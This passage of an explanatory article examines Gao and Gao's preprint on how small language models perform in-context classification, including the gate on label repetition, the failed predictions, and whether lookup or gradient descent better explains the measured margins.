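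In another version, the query's label was unpredictable whenever no label in the prompt repeated, so copying a label was then always wrong. Four of five training runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. The margin for the matching label was about 9 nats with repeated labels and about 2 without. Shifting the model's vectors along the direction that marks repetition could open or close the gate, but the effect varied between runs, and no run's gate could be both fully opened and fully closed this way.

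This experiment connects the training objective to a specific component, the gate. Changing the conditions under which retrieval lowers the loss affected whether the gate formed, while the parts that store and read the labels remained. The experiment doesn't show that a gate forms for the same reason in models trained on ordinary text, although that would be plausible if unrepeated labels in text often don't help predict what follows.

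### Failed predictions and limits

Several of Gao and Gao's predictions failed. A formula for the readers' attention, fitted to prompts with 12 demonstrations, worked for prompts with one demonstration per class but overestimated attention to matching labels in prompts with 18. The total attention a reader gives to matching labels was nearly fixed, so adding demonstrations leaves less for each one. This could help explain why order matters less in classification as demonstrations accumulate.

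Removing the seven late heads with the largest direct contributions should have lowered the margin by 0.3 to 0.5 nats, but the measured drop was 0.16 nats, with an interval that included zero. The route from the repeat detectors to the answer appeared only in Qwen. In SmolLM3, removing the detectors raised the margin by 0.90 nats.

The scope is also narrow. The main analysis covers two-class tasks with short sentences, labels that are almost all single tokens, and at most 12 demonstrations. It does not cover instructions, long answers or tasks with many classes. The paper is also a recent preprint.

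### Lookup or gradient descent?

These mechanisms are compatible with the training-objective account, because a network can achieve a low loss through such circuits. They are more of a challenge to the in-context gradient descent account. Gao and Gao conclude that in-context learning in their setting is retrieval, with no step that resembles a gradient update.

That contrast is too sharp for a single step of averaged gradient descent from a weight of zero. Such a step weights each label by how similar its input is to the query, which is a kind of lookup. Evidence that attention matches the query to demonstrations and copies their labels is therefore compatible with one gradient step, although the step in von Oswald and colleagues' construction lacks the normalisation in the readers' attention.

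The gate is better evidence against gradient descent. A simple gradient learner can learn from a label that appears once, whether or not any other label repeats. A gradient-descent account would need a separate mechanism to explain the gate.

The margins for different kinds of label allow a rough comparison between the effects of lookup and of the labels' usual meaning. Suppose that lookup adds the same amount to the margin whatever the labels, and that the usual meaning adds a fixed amount when the labels are ordinary and subtracts it when they are flipped. For the 4B model, the average margin with arbitrary labels is 1.60 nats, so on this assumption lookup adds 1.60 nats. The margin with flipped labels is 0.35 nats, so meaning subtracts 1.25 nats there, and the margin with ordinary labels should be about 2.8 nats.

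Suppose instead that the model starts with a preference for the labels' usual meanings and takes many small gradient steps on log loss. Flipped labels produce larger errors than ordinary ones, so they cause larger changes. If all sentences in a class are equally similar, we can again predict the margin for ordinary labels from the margins for arbitrary and flipped labels. The table compares both predictions with the measured margins, in nats.

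| Model size | Measured | Fixed-amount lookup | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.7B | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 4B | 5.4 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| 8B | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |

The lookup and gradient descent predictions are both too low at every model size, though gradient descent comes closer in the larger models. Gao and Gao suggest that simple lookup predicts too little because many more heads can copy a familiar word than an arbitrary one. But an advocate of gradient descent could equally explain its gap by assuming larger steps for familiar words. These gaps don't favour lookup unless someone can calculate the extra amount from the heads.

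A more decisive test would use the fact that gradient descent corrects errors. In the earlier one-weight example, the demonstrations were (1, 2) and (2, 2), and the step size was 0.2. With one step per demonstration, the second demonstration raises the weight by 0.48. If the first label were −2 instead of 2, the second demonstration would raise the weight by 1.12, because the error on it would be larger. In a pure lookup, changing the first label would not affect what the model copies from the second demonstration.

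Gao and Gao's paired prompts would suit this test. An experimenter could change one demonstration's label, keep the set of labels and their repetitions the same, and measure how much the readers copy from another demonstration. If they copied more when the changed label made that other demonstration more surprising, the model would be correcting errors as gradient descent does. If the amount stayed the same, lookup would be the better description.
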